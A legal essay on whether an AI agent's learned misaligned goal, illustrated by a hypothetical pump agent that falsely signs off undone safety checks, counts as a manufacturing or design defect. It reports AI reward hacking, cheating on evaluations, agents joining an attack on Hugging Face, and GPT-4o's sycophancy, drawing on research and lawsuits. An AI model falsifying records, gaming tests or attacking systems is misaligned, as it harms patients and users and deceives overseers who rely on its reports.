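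Such percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) object that most studies still use the original experiment's evaluation method. Its results depend on its small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned, and it can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. Their own benchmark tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. For example, two pump agents might each mishandle 10% of late jobs, one by signing off undone checks and the other by closing jobs without any record. A reader who saw only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the agents shared a disposition.

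Tests of commercial models show the same partial pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put three OpenAI models through simulations and counted how often each completed one kind of unsanctioned action. GPT-5.5 never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's main caveat is that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation. Astra's weights were the same in every run, so chance within each run determined whether the action appeared. The gap between Astra and Sol must come from differences between the models, but with only one trained model of each kind, we can't tell whether those differences came from the training recipes or from chance during training.

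A second count from 2026 is harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. That percentage is not the probability that a copy would misbehave on its own. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and many joined after reading what others had posted, so their decisions can't be treated as 1,200 independent tests.

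The percentage also depends on which agents are in the denominator. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running several models, and the 1,200 were those that took part on the message board. Of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. That is good evidence of a widespread readiness to join under those conditions, where other agents' messages were part of the trigger, but not of how many agents would have started an attack alone. Copies of the pump agent in different hospitals do not write to one another, so a test of its habit should exclude that influence by keeping the copies apart and giving each the same late jobs.

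### Repeating a training run with a new seed

These figures all describe models after training. To find out whether a disposition is an accident of one run, researchers have to train again from the same recipe. In an early example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reported on 100 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, their accuracies all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

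All 100 versions started from the same pretrained model and, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the random batching of their training examples. Yet some learned to use grammar, while others relied on something close to checking which words the two sentences had in common. Later work found that the two groups occupied separate regions in the space of possible weights, so they had settled on different solutions. For the pump company, a comparable result would be ten agents that all pass its acceptance test but behave quite differently when a technician is late.

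Training runs can also appear to differ more than they do because of which questions happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain with an unlimited supply of test questions. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the measured variation reflected real differences between runs. An expert who finds false sign-offs in one retrained agent and none in another would need enough test jobs to rule out the in-test selection of jobs as the explanation.

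The closest experiment to the pump agent is in *hacktrace* (2026), which studies reward hacking by models that learn to write code. It compared each model's pass rate on the visible tests with its pass rate on the full set. A large gap suggests that the model learned to satisfy the visible tests without solving the problem. With the training coefficient λ set to zero, ten seeds produced seven models classed as hacking, two that had collapsed and one classed as honest. The hacking models passed between 90% and 100% of the visible tests but under 2% of the full set.

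Seven of the ten models learned to hack, and the other three are poor evidence that the recipe could also produce honest agents. The two collapsed models passed no tests, and the "honest" one passed 8.3% of the visible tests and none of the full set. Every run that learned to do well on the visible tests did so by hacking, which suggests that the hacking comes from the recipe rather than the seed.

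With λ at 10, the outcome depended much more on the seed. Seven models ended up honest, two were hacking and one collapsed. One of the hacking models passed 92% of the visible tests and 7% of the full set, while honest models from the same recipe passed 42% to 55% of the visible tests and 23% to 45% of the full set. The other hacking model was borderline. The gap between its two pass rates was 33 points, compared with 25 for the worst honest model, and it passed more of the full set than two of the honest models did. The number of bad runs could therefore be one or two, depending on how the researchers separated hacking from honest models.

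Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often the training recipe produces a bad model. With two bad runs in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%. Selling more copies does not narrow that range, because ten thousand hospitals using the same weights provide plenty of evidence, but only about one training run.

Variation between runs can be larger than the effect of changing the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured how far their behaviour depended on their written reasoning. Under the objective that rewarded accuracy, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its direction changed with the seed. It was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the objective that rewarded faithful reasoning. The averages for the two objectives differ by less than 0.06, while the three accuracy runs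 span 0.18. Someone who had trained only one model under each objective might have mistaken variation between seeds for an effect of the reward.

Studies of emergent misalignment have so far given limited information about differences between seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds but reported the mean. A mean is a sensible estimate of a dataset's typical effect, but it can hide differences between runs, which a court would want to know about. In *hacktrace*, for example, the ten gaps with λ at 10 average about 22 points, which is within the range of the honest models, although one run had a gap of 85.

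Some indirect evidence suggests that emergent misalignment comes from the training recipe and the starting model rather than from chance in a particular run. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule of one fine-tuning task to see whether training could settle on a better-behaved solution. It found no run that was better aligned and fit the training data equally well. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning also partly predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. A predisposition that exists before fine-tuning is hard to attribute to chance during it. However, the study tried a limited set of schedules and might have missed a rare well-aligned run.

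Researchers are beginning to collect data that separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the individual run. *SimHack* (2026) describes one set of training records that tests the recipe across 31 settings, which vary learning rates, data order and other factors, and another that tests the run with ten seeds for each model. Such experiments usually repeat only the later stages of training, because pretraining a large model is expensive. As *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes, separating the effect of a pretraining run from that of its data recipe takes two pretraining runs on one recipe. If the pump agent's habit partly depends on an accident of pretraining, ten new rounds of reinforcement learning from the same starting model could all reproduce it and make the later recipe seem more responsible than it is.

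### Errors that recur across developers

If models from different companies share a failure, an accident in one training run is an unlikely explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two good models agree whenever both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

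Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. Rival products may therefore become more alike as they improve.

Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts people too, and random choice is a weak baseline. The study still bears on whether a hospital could rely on a second company's AI to audit the pump agent. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was worse for models from the same company or family. Another developer's auditor should be more independent than a second copy of the agent, but it could still miss some of the same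 errors.

There is less evidence that models share misaligned behaviour than that they share wrong answers in examinations, which are not goals. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. The Decoder gives rates for five models from two developers, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The cheating is more likely to come from both companies rewarding models for completing tasks that a computer can check than from five unrelated accidents of training, although the evaluations may also have encouraged cheating more than usual.

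### What repeated runs would show about the pump agent

Suppose the company retrained its agent from the same recipe with ten new seeds and tested each version on thousands of late jobs. If a bad trait varies by seed, the training run resembles a production step. The recipe usually works, but one run went wrong and the company copied the result. If the trait recurs across seeds, the recipe is at fault, and the company can't plausibly call the trait an accident.

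If two of ten training runs produced a bad agent, neither description would fit neatly. The recipe would carry a known risk that materialises in only some runs, like the pump design whose relay sticks in one unit in 5,000. But the sticking relays are scattered among sound pumps, whereas the company chooses one trained agent and sends copies of it to every hospital. A 20% chance of a bad run therefore means a 20% chance that all the hospitals get the habit and an 80% chance that none does. The company can also inspect that one agent before copying it, whereas a relay manufacturer has no single item to inspect.

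Even after ten clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, and the patient cannot run the experiment herself without the company's data and computers. Investigators have begun to ask for such evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of serious incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR's own inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

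Without such an experiment, the best guess is that the pump agent's recipe caused the problem. Its reward favoured signing off without waiting, so almost any run that explored enough would find the shortcut. That is roughly what happened in *hacktrace* with λ at zero. If the company changed the seed but not the reward, it would probably keep getting agents that sign off undone checks.

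## The argument that a shared misaligned goal is a manufacturing defect

The patient's lawyers can argue for a manufacturing defect, and so for strict liability, from three premises:

1. Any departure of a product from its intended design is a manufacturing defect, however careful the maker was.
2. The behaviour specification states the agent's intended design.
3. The agent's learned goal, to close jobs whether or not anyone has done the check, departs from that specification.

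If all three hold, the company is liable for the overdose as long as the habit caused it, and the patient does not have to show that anyone could have built a safer agent. It also doesn't matter whether the habit came from the reward or from bad luck in one training run, so she doesn't need to have the agent retrained with new seeds to find out which. Beyond pumps, the argument would make any developer strictly liable whenever its model injured someone by doing something the developer's specification forbids.

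### Whether a flaw in every unit can count

Ramakrishnan, however, considers a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and concludes that this malfunction probably isn't a manufacturing defect, because lawyers generally understand such defects as flaws in the construction of a particular product, not of a whole product line. *Design Defects* likewise limits a manufacturing defect claim to a single unit.

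For support, Ramakrishnan cites a 2017 article on autonomous vehicles by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. Geistfeld's examples of manufacturing defects are contaminated or flawed materials, faulty assembly and faulty packaging. All of these are mistakes in production, and such a mistake can affect many units. A contaminated drum of resin, for example, could spoil a month's output of cars. The examples therefore support the view that a manufacturing defect requires a mistake in production better than they support the view that the mistake must affect only one or two units. Requiring a mistake in production is still a problem for the patient, because the pump company may have trained its agent exactly as it planned.

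Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about how to classify flaws that many units share. Both cases involved military equipment. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The defence does not cover manufacturing defects, so a contractor wants the court to find that the flaw was in the design, as the pump company would.

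The Eleventh Circuit's *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989) arose from the death of Captain Theodore Harduvel, whose F-16 hit a mountain ridge in South Korea in 1982. His widow's experts blamed wire chafing. They said wires had rubbed against each other or parts of the plane until they shorted, leaving him without instruments in cloud. General Dynamics blamed a reaction to his medication. The jury found both design and manufacturing defects and awarded $3.1 million.

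The appeals court reversed. Lewis Powell, a retired Supreme Court justice, noted in the opinion he wrote that tort law often separates "aberrational" defects from those that occur throughout a product line. The widow's main expert had relied on reports of chafing in many F-16s, and there was no direct evidence of a particular flaw in how General Dynamics had built this one. The F-16 had more than eleven miles of wire, much of it packed close together. Powell concluded that the widow had described a typical F-16 with a risky design.

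He also restated the distinction as one between an unintended configuration and an intended configuration that has unwanted results. The two versions lead to the same result for aircraft wiring, but they may not for the pump agent. The agent's habit is in every copy, so it is not aberrational. But nobody at the company intended any particular configuration of the weights, so the patient can argue that the configuration is unintended. The company can reply that it sold what it intended to sell, which was whatever weights its training produced.

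A year later, the Fifth Circuit took a different view in *Mitchell v. Lone Star Ammunition, Inc.* (1990). During a Marine Corps exercise in 1986, a mortar shell exploded inside its tube, killing two Marines and shattering a third man's leg. Investigators found four shells with cracked bodies in the same lot. A military inspection found 573 shells with gaps in the explosive filling that violated the government's requirements, including at least 27 with gaps more than an inch across. The contract allowed gaps of up to 1/32 of an inch. A jury awarded $2.8 million against the company that had made the shell bodies and the company that had filled them.

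Both companies cited the F-16 decision. The Fifth Circuit called that decision's reasoning on aberrational defects "unfortunate", because a manufacturer's poor workmanship could produce a flaw in an entire line. It preferred to ask how far the manufacturer was responsible for the flaw, which it judged largely by whether the product conformed to the specifications. The shells did not conform, so they had a manufacturing defect regardless of how many shared it.

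This is the better rule on how common a manufacturing defect can be. If a flaw had to be rare, a bottler that set its furnace wrongly for a day would face strict liability, while one that set it wrongly for a year could argue that all its bottles were alike and demand proof of a safer design. The decision gives the patient only limited support, though. It concerned one lot of shells, and the remark about entire product lines is in a footnote. The court's hypothetical also involved poor workmanship, and the pump company's workmanship may not have been poor. Both courts were defining the terms for a federal defence meant to protect the government's own decisions about weapons, so a state court hearing her case would not have to follow either.

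She can bring both a design claim and a manufacturing claim over the same accident, and one may survive if the other fails. In a later suit over a McDonnell Douglas aircraft, a trial judge used the contractor defence to dismiss both claims, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the dismissal of the manufacturing claim.

### Whether a behaviour specification is a blueprint

If the classification doesn't depend on how many copies share the goal, the company's best reply is that the agent never departed from its design. It will argue that the design was the training recipe, that its engineers used the data, reward and procedure they had planned, and that the agent is what this recipe produces. On this view, the behaviour specification only described what the engineers hoped to get.

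The shell makers made a similar argument. The Army had approved the procedure for assembling the shells and the plan for inspecting them. The maker of the shell bodies claimed that it had asked to test every one with magnetic particles instead of testing a sample, and that the government had never answered. The companies argued that any bad shell resulted from a defective process that the government had designed. The Fifth Circuit rejected this because the government had approved a process but had never authorised cracks or oversized gaps. It even treated the inspection plan, however ineffective, as evidence that the government would not tolerate such faults.

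The pump company's position is weaker in one respect, since it chose both the process and the requirement and can't blame a government for them. On this view, a finished product that doesn't meet its specification has a manufacturing defect even if the company followed its recipe perfectly, just as a shell can be defective even if its maker followed the assembly procedure perfectly.

But the shell specification gave a limit in fractions of an inch, which an inspector could check by looking inside a shell. The behaviour specification describes conduct, and nobody can examine the weights and measure how far they are from honest record-keeping. The F-16 decision helps the company here. The trial judge had reasoned that a plane with chafed wires had a manufacturing defect because military specification 5088E prohibited wire chafing on aircraft. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed. It described 5088E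 as a general admonition against an unwanted condition, and held that such a "generic performance directive" could not turn every undesirable condition into a manufacturing defect.

A ban on false sign-offs looks similar to a ban on chafing, because each names a bad result without specifying how to avoid it. The patient can argue that the military specification covered all aircraft, not the F-16 specifically, whereas the company wrote its rule for this agent and this task. The shell case also shows that a requirement need not be very precise. The contract for the shell bodies gave no acceptable failure rate for cracks, and the Fifth Circuit allowed the jury to infer from this omission, together with testimony, that the specification permitted no cracks.

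Judges have disagreed about whether a target of this sort is also a promise that each unit will meet it. *Miller v. United Technologies Corp* followed the crash of an Egyptian F-16 whose main fuel pump had failed after 230 hours, far short of its expected life. One judge complained that the majority had allowed a figure for maximum operating hours to be read as a warranty that the pump would run safely for 600 hours. In that judge's view, a contractor that missed a mere safety goal had not failed to conform to anything.

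Developers' own descriptions of their specifications give some support for reading them as designs and some for reading them as aims. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec set out the intended behaviour of the company's models but acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 likewise warned that training is imperfect and that parts of the model's character would probably not fit the document. The phrase "intended behaviour" is close to the Restatement's "intended design", but the admissions that models may fall short sound more like a company describing an aim.

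Such admissions should not settle the question. Every bottler knows that some bottles will crack, and printing this on its drawings would not let it escape strict liability. It seems more useful to ask what the company did with its specification. If its engineers scored the agent's answers against the specification during training, and managers refused to release any version that broke the rule on sign-offs too often, the specification worked much like the limit of 1/32 of an inch. If the company published the specification but the engineers never opened it, it was closer to advertising. A promise in advertising may have its own legal consequences, but it does not show what the engineers were trying to make.

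The company might object that its release test allowed for some failures. If it accepted agents that falsely signed off up to 1% of late jobs, and this one did so on 0.8%, the agent passed. The patient would answer that the specification forbids false sign-offs without exception, and that the internal tolerance is only the company's decision about how many violations to accept. The shell case supports her only in part, because that contract contained no tolerance for cracks. If a court applied the release test instead, it would have to decide whether 1% was acceptable, which is a question about design.

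### Specifications that are vague or conflict

In the example, the specification plainly forbids what the agent did, but many cases will be less clear. A specification for an agent has to cover situations that its writers did not foresee, so much of it will consist of general instructions, such as to be helpful, to be honest and to follow the customer's wishes, which can conflict. Suppose a hospital tells the agent to close every job by the end of the shift. Five minutes before the shift ends, a technician writes, "Pump 14 fine, will finish the paperwork tomorrow," and the agent signs off the check. Readers of the specification will disagree about whether the agent made a false record or interpreted the technician's message sensibly.

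A jury can decide which reading of the specification is right, as juries do with contracts. But if it has to ask what a sensible agent would have done, it is no longer comparing the product with a plan, and that comparison was the main reason for making liability strict. The manufacturing argument is therefore stronger when the specification gives a definite rule than when it requires judgement.

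The wording of the rule also determines whether the agent has departed from it. Suppose a technician dishonestly records a check as done, and the agent relies on that entry. If the rule is "never sign off a check that nobody did", the agent has broken it, even though nothing is wrong with its weights. If the rule is "sign off only when the record contains a completed test reading", the agent has complied. The patient's complaint is about a learned disposition, which a single wrong entry would not establish. Her best evidence would be that the agent repeatedly signs off checks without any reading when technicians are late.

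The date of the specification also matters, because developers revise their specifications and a product must be defective when it leaves the seller's hands. Harduvel's widow argued that his plane lacked a smaller power panel, which General Dynamics had introduced to reduce chafing. The Eleventh Circuit found that the change began with a later production block, so his plane had the panel that its design called for. By the same reasoning, if the company added a rule against false sign-offs after the overdose, that rule could not show that the earlier agent had departed from its design. Timing is more complicated for an agent that hospitals use over the internet, because the company can update it at any time, but the relevant version is the one that handled the patient's pump.

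### Geistfeld's objection that the rule would penalise safeguards

A company that wanted to avoid strict liability under this argument could write a vaguer specification, or none. Geistfeld published a broader version of this worry in July 2026. His views may carry particular weight because he is the reporter, or principal drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

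The argument starts from the Third Restatement's decision to define a manufacturing defect by the maker's manifest intent, meaning the intent its design makes plain. This definition works for physical goods because their designs usually specify how a part should operate. For example, a manufacturer intends an airbag to inflate in response to certain physical triggers. If the airbag inflates as specified and the passenger is injured anyway, the airbag has not malfunctioned.

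Developers of AI tend to define safety measures by the result they want, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended design of such a measure is then the safe outcome, so any harm it fails to prevent counts as a departure from the design, however careful the developer was or unavoidable the failure. The developer would be strictly liable whenever the measure was less than perfect. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it falls on developers for trying to make their systems safer.

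In an invented example of how the tax could work, the pump agent would injure 40 patients a year without a safeguard, and 1 in 10 of them could prove a design defect, so the company would have to compensate 4 people. The company then adds a filter to stop false sign-offs, which prevents 80% of the injuries. Each of the eight patients still hurt can now argue that the filter failed to do what the company intended. If the company is strictly liable to all eight, it must compensate twice as many people as before, even though the filter prevented 32 injuries.

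The result depends on how well the filter works and how often patients would win without it. If the filter prevented 95% of the injuries, the company would owe compensation to only 2 people, so adding it would save money. The original filter would also save money if half the patients could prove a design defect, since the company would then owe 20 people without it. Once one company had shown that a cheap filter worked, patients injured by a rival's agent could use it as evidence of a safer design. The tax is therefore likely to be worst for new, moderately effective safeguards, which are the ones developers most need to try.

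Geistfeld's solution is to reinterpret section 402A of the Second Restatement, which lawyers widely assume was written for manufacturing defects. Building on work by Michael Green, he argues that the section rested on a warranty in tort, which a product breached when it malfunctioned in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. This warranty came from the common law and was separate from the warranties in a sales contract. An injured person could rely on it without having a contract with the seller or giving the seller prompt notice, and the seller could not simply disclaim it.

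A court that followed him would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, not whether it departed from what the developer intended. Consumers who have received an adequate warning of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to eliminate every risk. An injury alone would no longer prove a malfunction, and a developer that added a safeguard would not be in breach every time the safeguard failed to prevent an accident.

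The objection is strong against the most ambitious form of the patient's argument, in which any forbidden outcome proves a defect, but weaker against her actual complaint. A rule that the agent may sign off only when it has a completed test reading is more like the airbag's trigger than like "do not crash". An agent that signs off without the reading has failed at a specified step, even if the pump turns out to be sound. If courts limited the manufacturing argument to rules of this kind, a developer would not be strictly liable merely because a patient was hurt.

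That would reduce the disadvantage of writing a precise rule but not remove it. A developer could still avoid liability by leaving the rule out, whereas a bottler cannot make bottles without deciding how thick the glass should be. Some developers would keep the rule anyway because customers demand it. Hospitals, for example, may refuse to buy an agent if its developer will not state that it waits for the test. But courts would be relying on buyers to keep specifications strict, even though much of the risk falls on patients, who do not choose which agent to buy.

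Geistfeld's remedy has its own difficulty in this case, because it is unclear whose expectations count. A hospital might have read a warning that the agent sometimes makes record-keeping errors, but the patient almost certainly did not. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that developers can shape what consumers expect through the information they provide, and that an effective warning generally has to reach the people who use or oversee the product rather than the person it injures. A vague warning to hospitals should not make false safety records an expected feature of the agent. Even after a specific warning, the parties could still dispute whether the behavior was an inherent danger of such agents or a consequence of this company's reward.

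### Herbosch's case for treating bad training as bad manufacturing

Herbosch would reach strict liability without using the behaviour specification. He asks what counts as the product. On a broad view, the product includes the finished parameters (weights), the underlying model and the training process that produced them. The training process is then part of the design, and a mistake in it is a design defect. On a narrow view, the product is only the parameters and the operations that turn an input into an output. Training is then more like manufacturing, and the data resemble a component. Flawed data could therefore be a manufacturing defect, just as flawed steel could be.

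He accepts that whether to take the narrow view may depend on the circumstances, such as whether the developer or the customer did most of the training. He acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way, and that a model can produce wrong outputs for other reasons. He also accepts that, under current law, errors caused by the general imperfection of AI systems are not manufacturing defects. He describes applying the two categories to AI as "somewhat forced".

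He prefers the manufacturing label mainly for economic reasons. He argues that developers should in principle be strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, because this would encourage them to improve the agents and explain their limits. He makes exceptions where the harm follows from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision, and where much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer and its customers. Design-defect law falls short of this standard because it leaves the loss with the victim if the developer behaved reasonably. Classifying poor training data "or, more broadly, inadequate training" as a manufacturing defect would move the law closer to what he wants.

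One of Herbosch's examples of a person with little control over the risk is a patient whose hospital uses an AI agent without her knowledge, so his policy argument applies well to the overdose. It is harder to say whether the pump agent's training counts as flawed. The training records may have accurately shown which jobs were closed. The problem was that the company rewarded closing jobs. Unlike "flawed data", the phrase "inadequate training" describes this naturally, but only because it is so broad.

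The proposal's breadth is a problem because a court can call training inadequate only by comparing it with something. If the court compares it with what a reasonable developer would have done, it applies a standard close to negligence under the name of strict liability. If it treats any training that results in harm as inadequate, every harmful error becomes a manufacturing defect, which is what Geistfeld fears. Comparing the training with the developer's own plan for it best fits the existing rule. This keeps liability strict without requiring the court to judge the plan, but it covers far fewer cases than Herbosch would like.

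### Errors in carrying out the recipe

Some cases are manufacturing defects on almost any view because the training did not follow the plan. This includes the view of a company that insists its training recipe is the design. The table sorts several versions of the pump agent's failure.

| What went wrong | Who receives the flaw | Departure from the recipe or the finished file? | Likely classification |
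|---|---|---|---|
| A disk error corrupts the weight file on one hospital's server | One hospital | Yes | Manufacturing defect |
| An engineer corrupts the master file before the company copies it | Every hospital | Yes | Manufacturing defect, if a shared flaw can qualify |
| Labellers mark undone checks as done, against their instructions | Every hospital | Yes | Manufacturing defect, if a shared flaw can qualify |
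| A programming error reverses the sign of the reward | Every hospital | Yes | Manufacturing defect, if a shared flaw can qualify |
| The instructions themselves tell labellers to treat any signed record as a completed check | Every hospital | No | Design defect, unless the behaviour specification is the intended design |
| The reward favours closed jobs, as the company planned | Every hospital | No | Design defect, unless the behaviour specification is the intended design |

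*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a real case of a reversed reward. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people liked least. The same bug flipped a penalty that normally kept the model's writing close to ordinary language, so the model remained fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished.

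That model had a misaligned goal, and every copy of it would have had the same one. Yet a lawyer could show that something had gone wrong in production without a behaviour specification, because the code did the opposite of what the recipe called for. The example therefore helps the patient. It shows that a learned disposition can depart from a plan even on the company's preferred account of the plan, and that a flaw is not a design choice just because every copy has it.

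Developers have disclosed less dramatic errors since. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported that early versions of the model had been too willing to follow harmful system prompts. It had accidentally left out a dataset intended to prevent this, and restoring the dataset largely fixed the problem. If the company had sold one of those early versions, the omission would have resembled Villasenor's example of software that lacks a planned feature through an oversight. In September 2025, Anthropic also reported that a faulty configuration on some of its servers had caused Claude to insert stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. This is the closest of these examples to a single cracked bottle, because the fault affected only some requests and the weights were sound.

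Mislabelled data are harder to classify than the table suggests, because large datasets nearly always contain some wrong labels. If the company's plan allowed for 2% and the labellers got 2% wrong, they followed the plan, and a patient harmed by the result would have to challenge the 2% figure. Labellers who got 20% wrong would have departed from the plan. If the plan gave no figure, a court might infer that the company intended its labels to be correct, much as the jury could infer that the shell contract allowed no cracks. The patient would still have to show that the wrong labels helped to produce the false sign-offs, which may require the company to retrain the agent with the labels corrected.

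The pump agent's classification could depend on what the engineers' plan in the company's files said to reward, even if the agent's weights and the overdose it caused were the same in either case. If the plan said to reward completed checks and a programmer mistakenly connected the reward to the field for closed jobs, the patient can point to a production error and argue for strict liability without relying on the behaviour specification. If the plan said to reward closed jobs, the programmer followed it, and the patient must persuade the court that the agent's intended design was the specification rather than the plan.

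## The argument that a shared misaligned goal is a design defect

If the pump company planned to reward closed jobs and its engineers carried out the plan, the patient can attack the plan itself. Her argument would run like this:

1. A flaw that every unit has because of how its maker conceived the product is a design defect.
2. The company chose the data, the rewards and the safeguards for its agent.
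3. Those choices produced the agent's goal of closing jobs whether or not anyone has done the check.

This argument does not depend on the behaviour specification. A company with a vague specification, or none, would be as exposed to liability as one with strict rules, so Geistfeld's worry about penalising developers who write safeguards down does not arise. But the patient's claim would be strict liability in little more than name, because the patient would have to persuade a jury that the company planned badly.

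Few lawyers would dispute the first premise. It covers only flaws that come from how the maker conceived the product, so it doesn't apply to the bottler whose furnace is wrong for a year. The other two premises are more open to dispute, because a company can choose every part of a training process without choosing the disposition it produces.

### How claimants have pleaded it

Most writers treat a learned flaw as a design question. Ramakrishnan doubts that it fits the category of manufacturing defects, and even Herbosch accepts that under current law this category does not cover ordinary AI errors. Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) also discusses harms from AI mainly in terms of design defects and failures to warn.

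People who sue AI companies have also alleged design defects. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy who had died by suicide brought *Raine v. OpenAI*. According to the law firm Anderson Kill's summary, they allege that ChatGPT validated the boy's suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. They argue that ChatGPT's design and "reinforcement mechanisms" made this foreseeable, and that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, they also complain that the chatbot failed to disengage, and that a design meant to hold users' attention conflicted with the company's safety protocols. They plead negligence as well.

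Later complaints follow this pattern. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) pleads strict liability for design defect and failure to warn, as well as negligence. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Their claims, as listed in Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, include defective design but not a manufacturing defect.

Claimants have practical reasons to allege a design defect. They rarely have the developer's internal plans when they sue, so they would struggle to show that the chatbot departed from them, but they can describe how it behaved. They can also avoid arguing over whether software in general is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that courts have been asking whether particular features work like the parts or safety mechanisms of an ordinary product, which is roughly how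 the claims in *Garcia* survived.

Classifying a shared misaligned goal as a design defect also fits what many claimants believe about the company's motive. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety, and presented the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and build dependency. If that is true, ChatGPT did what its makers wanted, and the flaw is a design defect under any definition. The pump patient can't easily argue this, because the company in her case had a written rule against false sign-offs, so her argument has to work for a disposition that the company did not want.

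Claimants who blame the same model may not all be alleging the same defect. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court, and OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's suit as a duplicate of hers. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encourages delusions that lead to harming others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encourages delusions that lead to self-harm. By that reasoning, a finding that the pump agent falsifies safety checks might not help a hospital whose copy falsified drug inventories.

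It is not yet clear what courts will accept. Early in 2026, Mondaq noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. In February, a San Francisco court coordinated *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI, twelve in all according to the National Law Review. By 1 December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in Focal News, a small local outlet. That day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

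OpenAI disputes that design-defect law applies to ChatGPT. In October it told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It made a similar argument in California in November, calling ChatGPT a dynamic online service.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4o

The third premise, that a developer's choices produce the goal, is usually hard to test from outside, but OpenAI has described one case in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had already forbidden sycophancy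 in its Model Spec. As with the pump agent, everyone who used the update got a model that broke its developer's written rule.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

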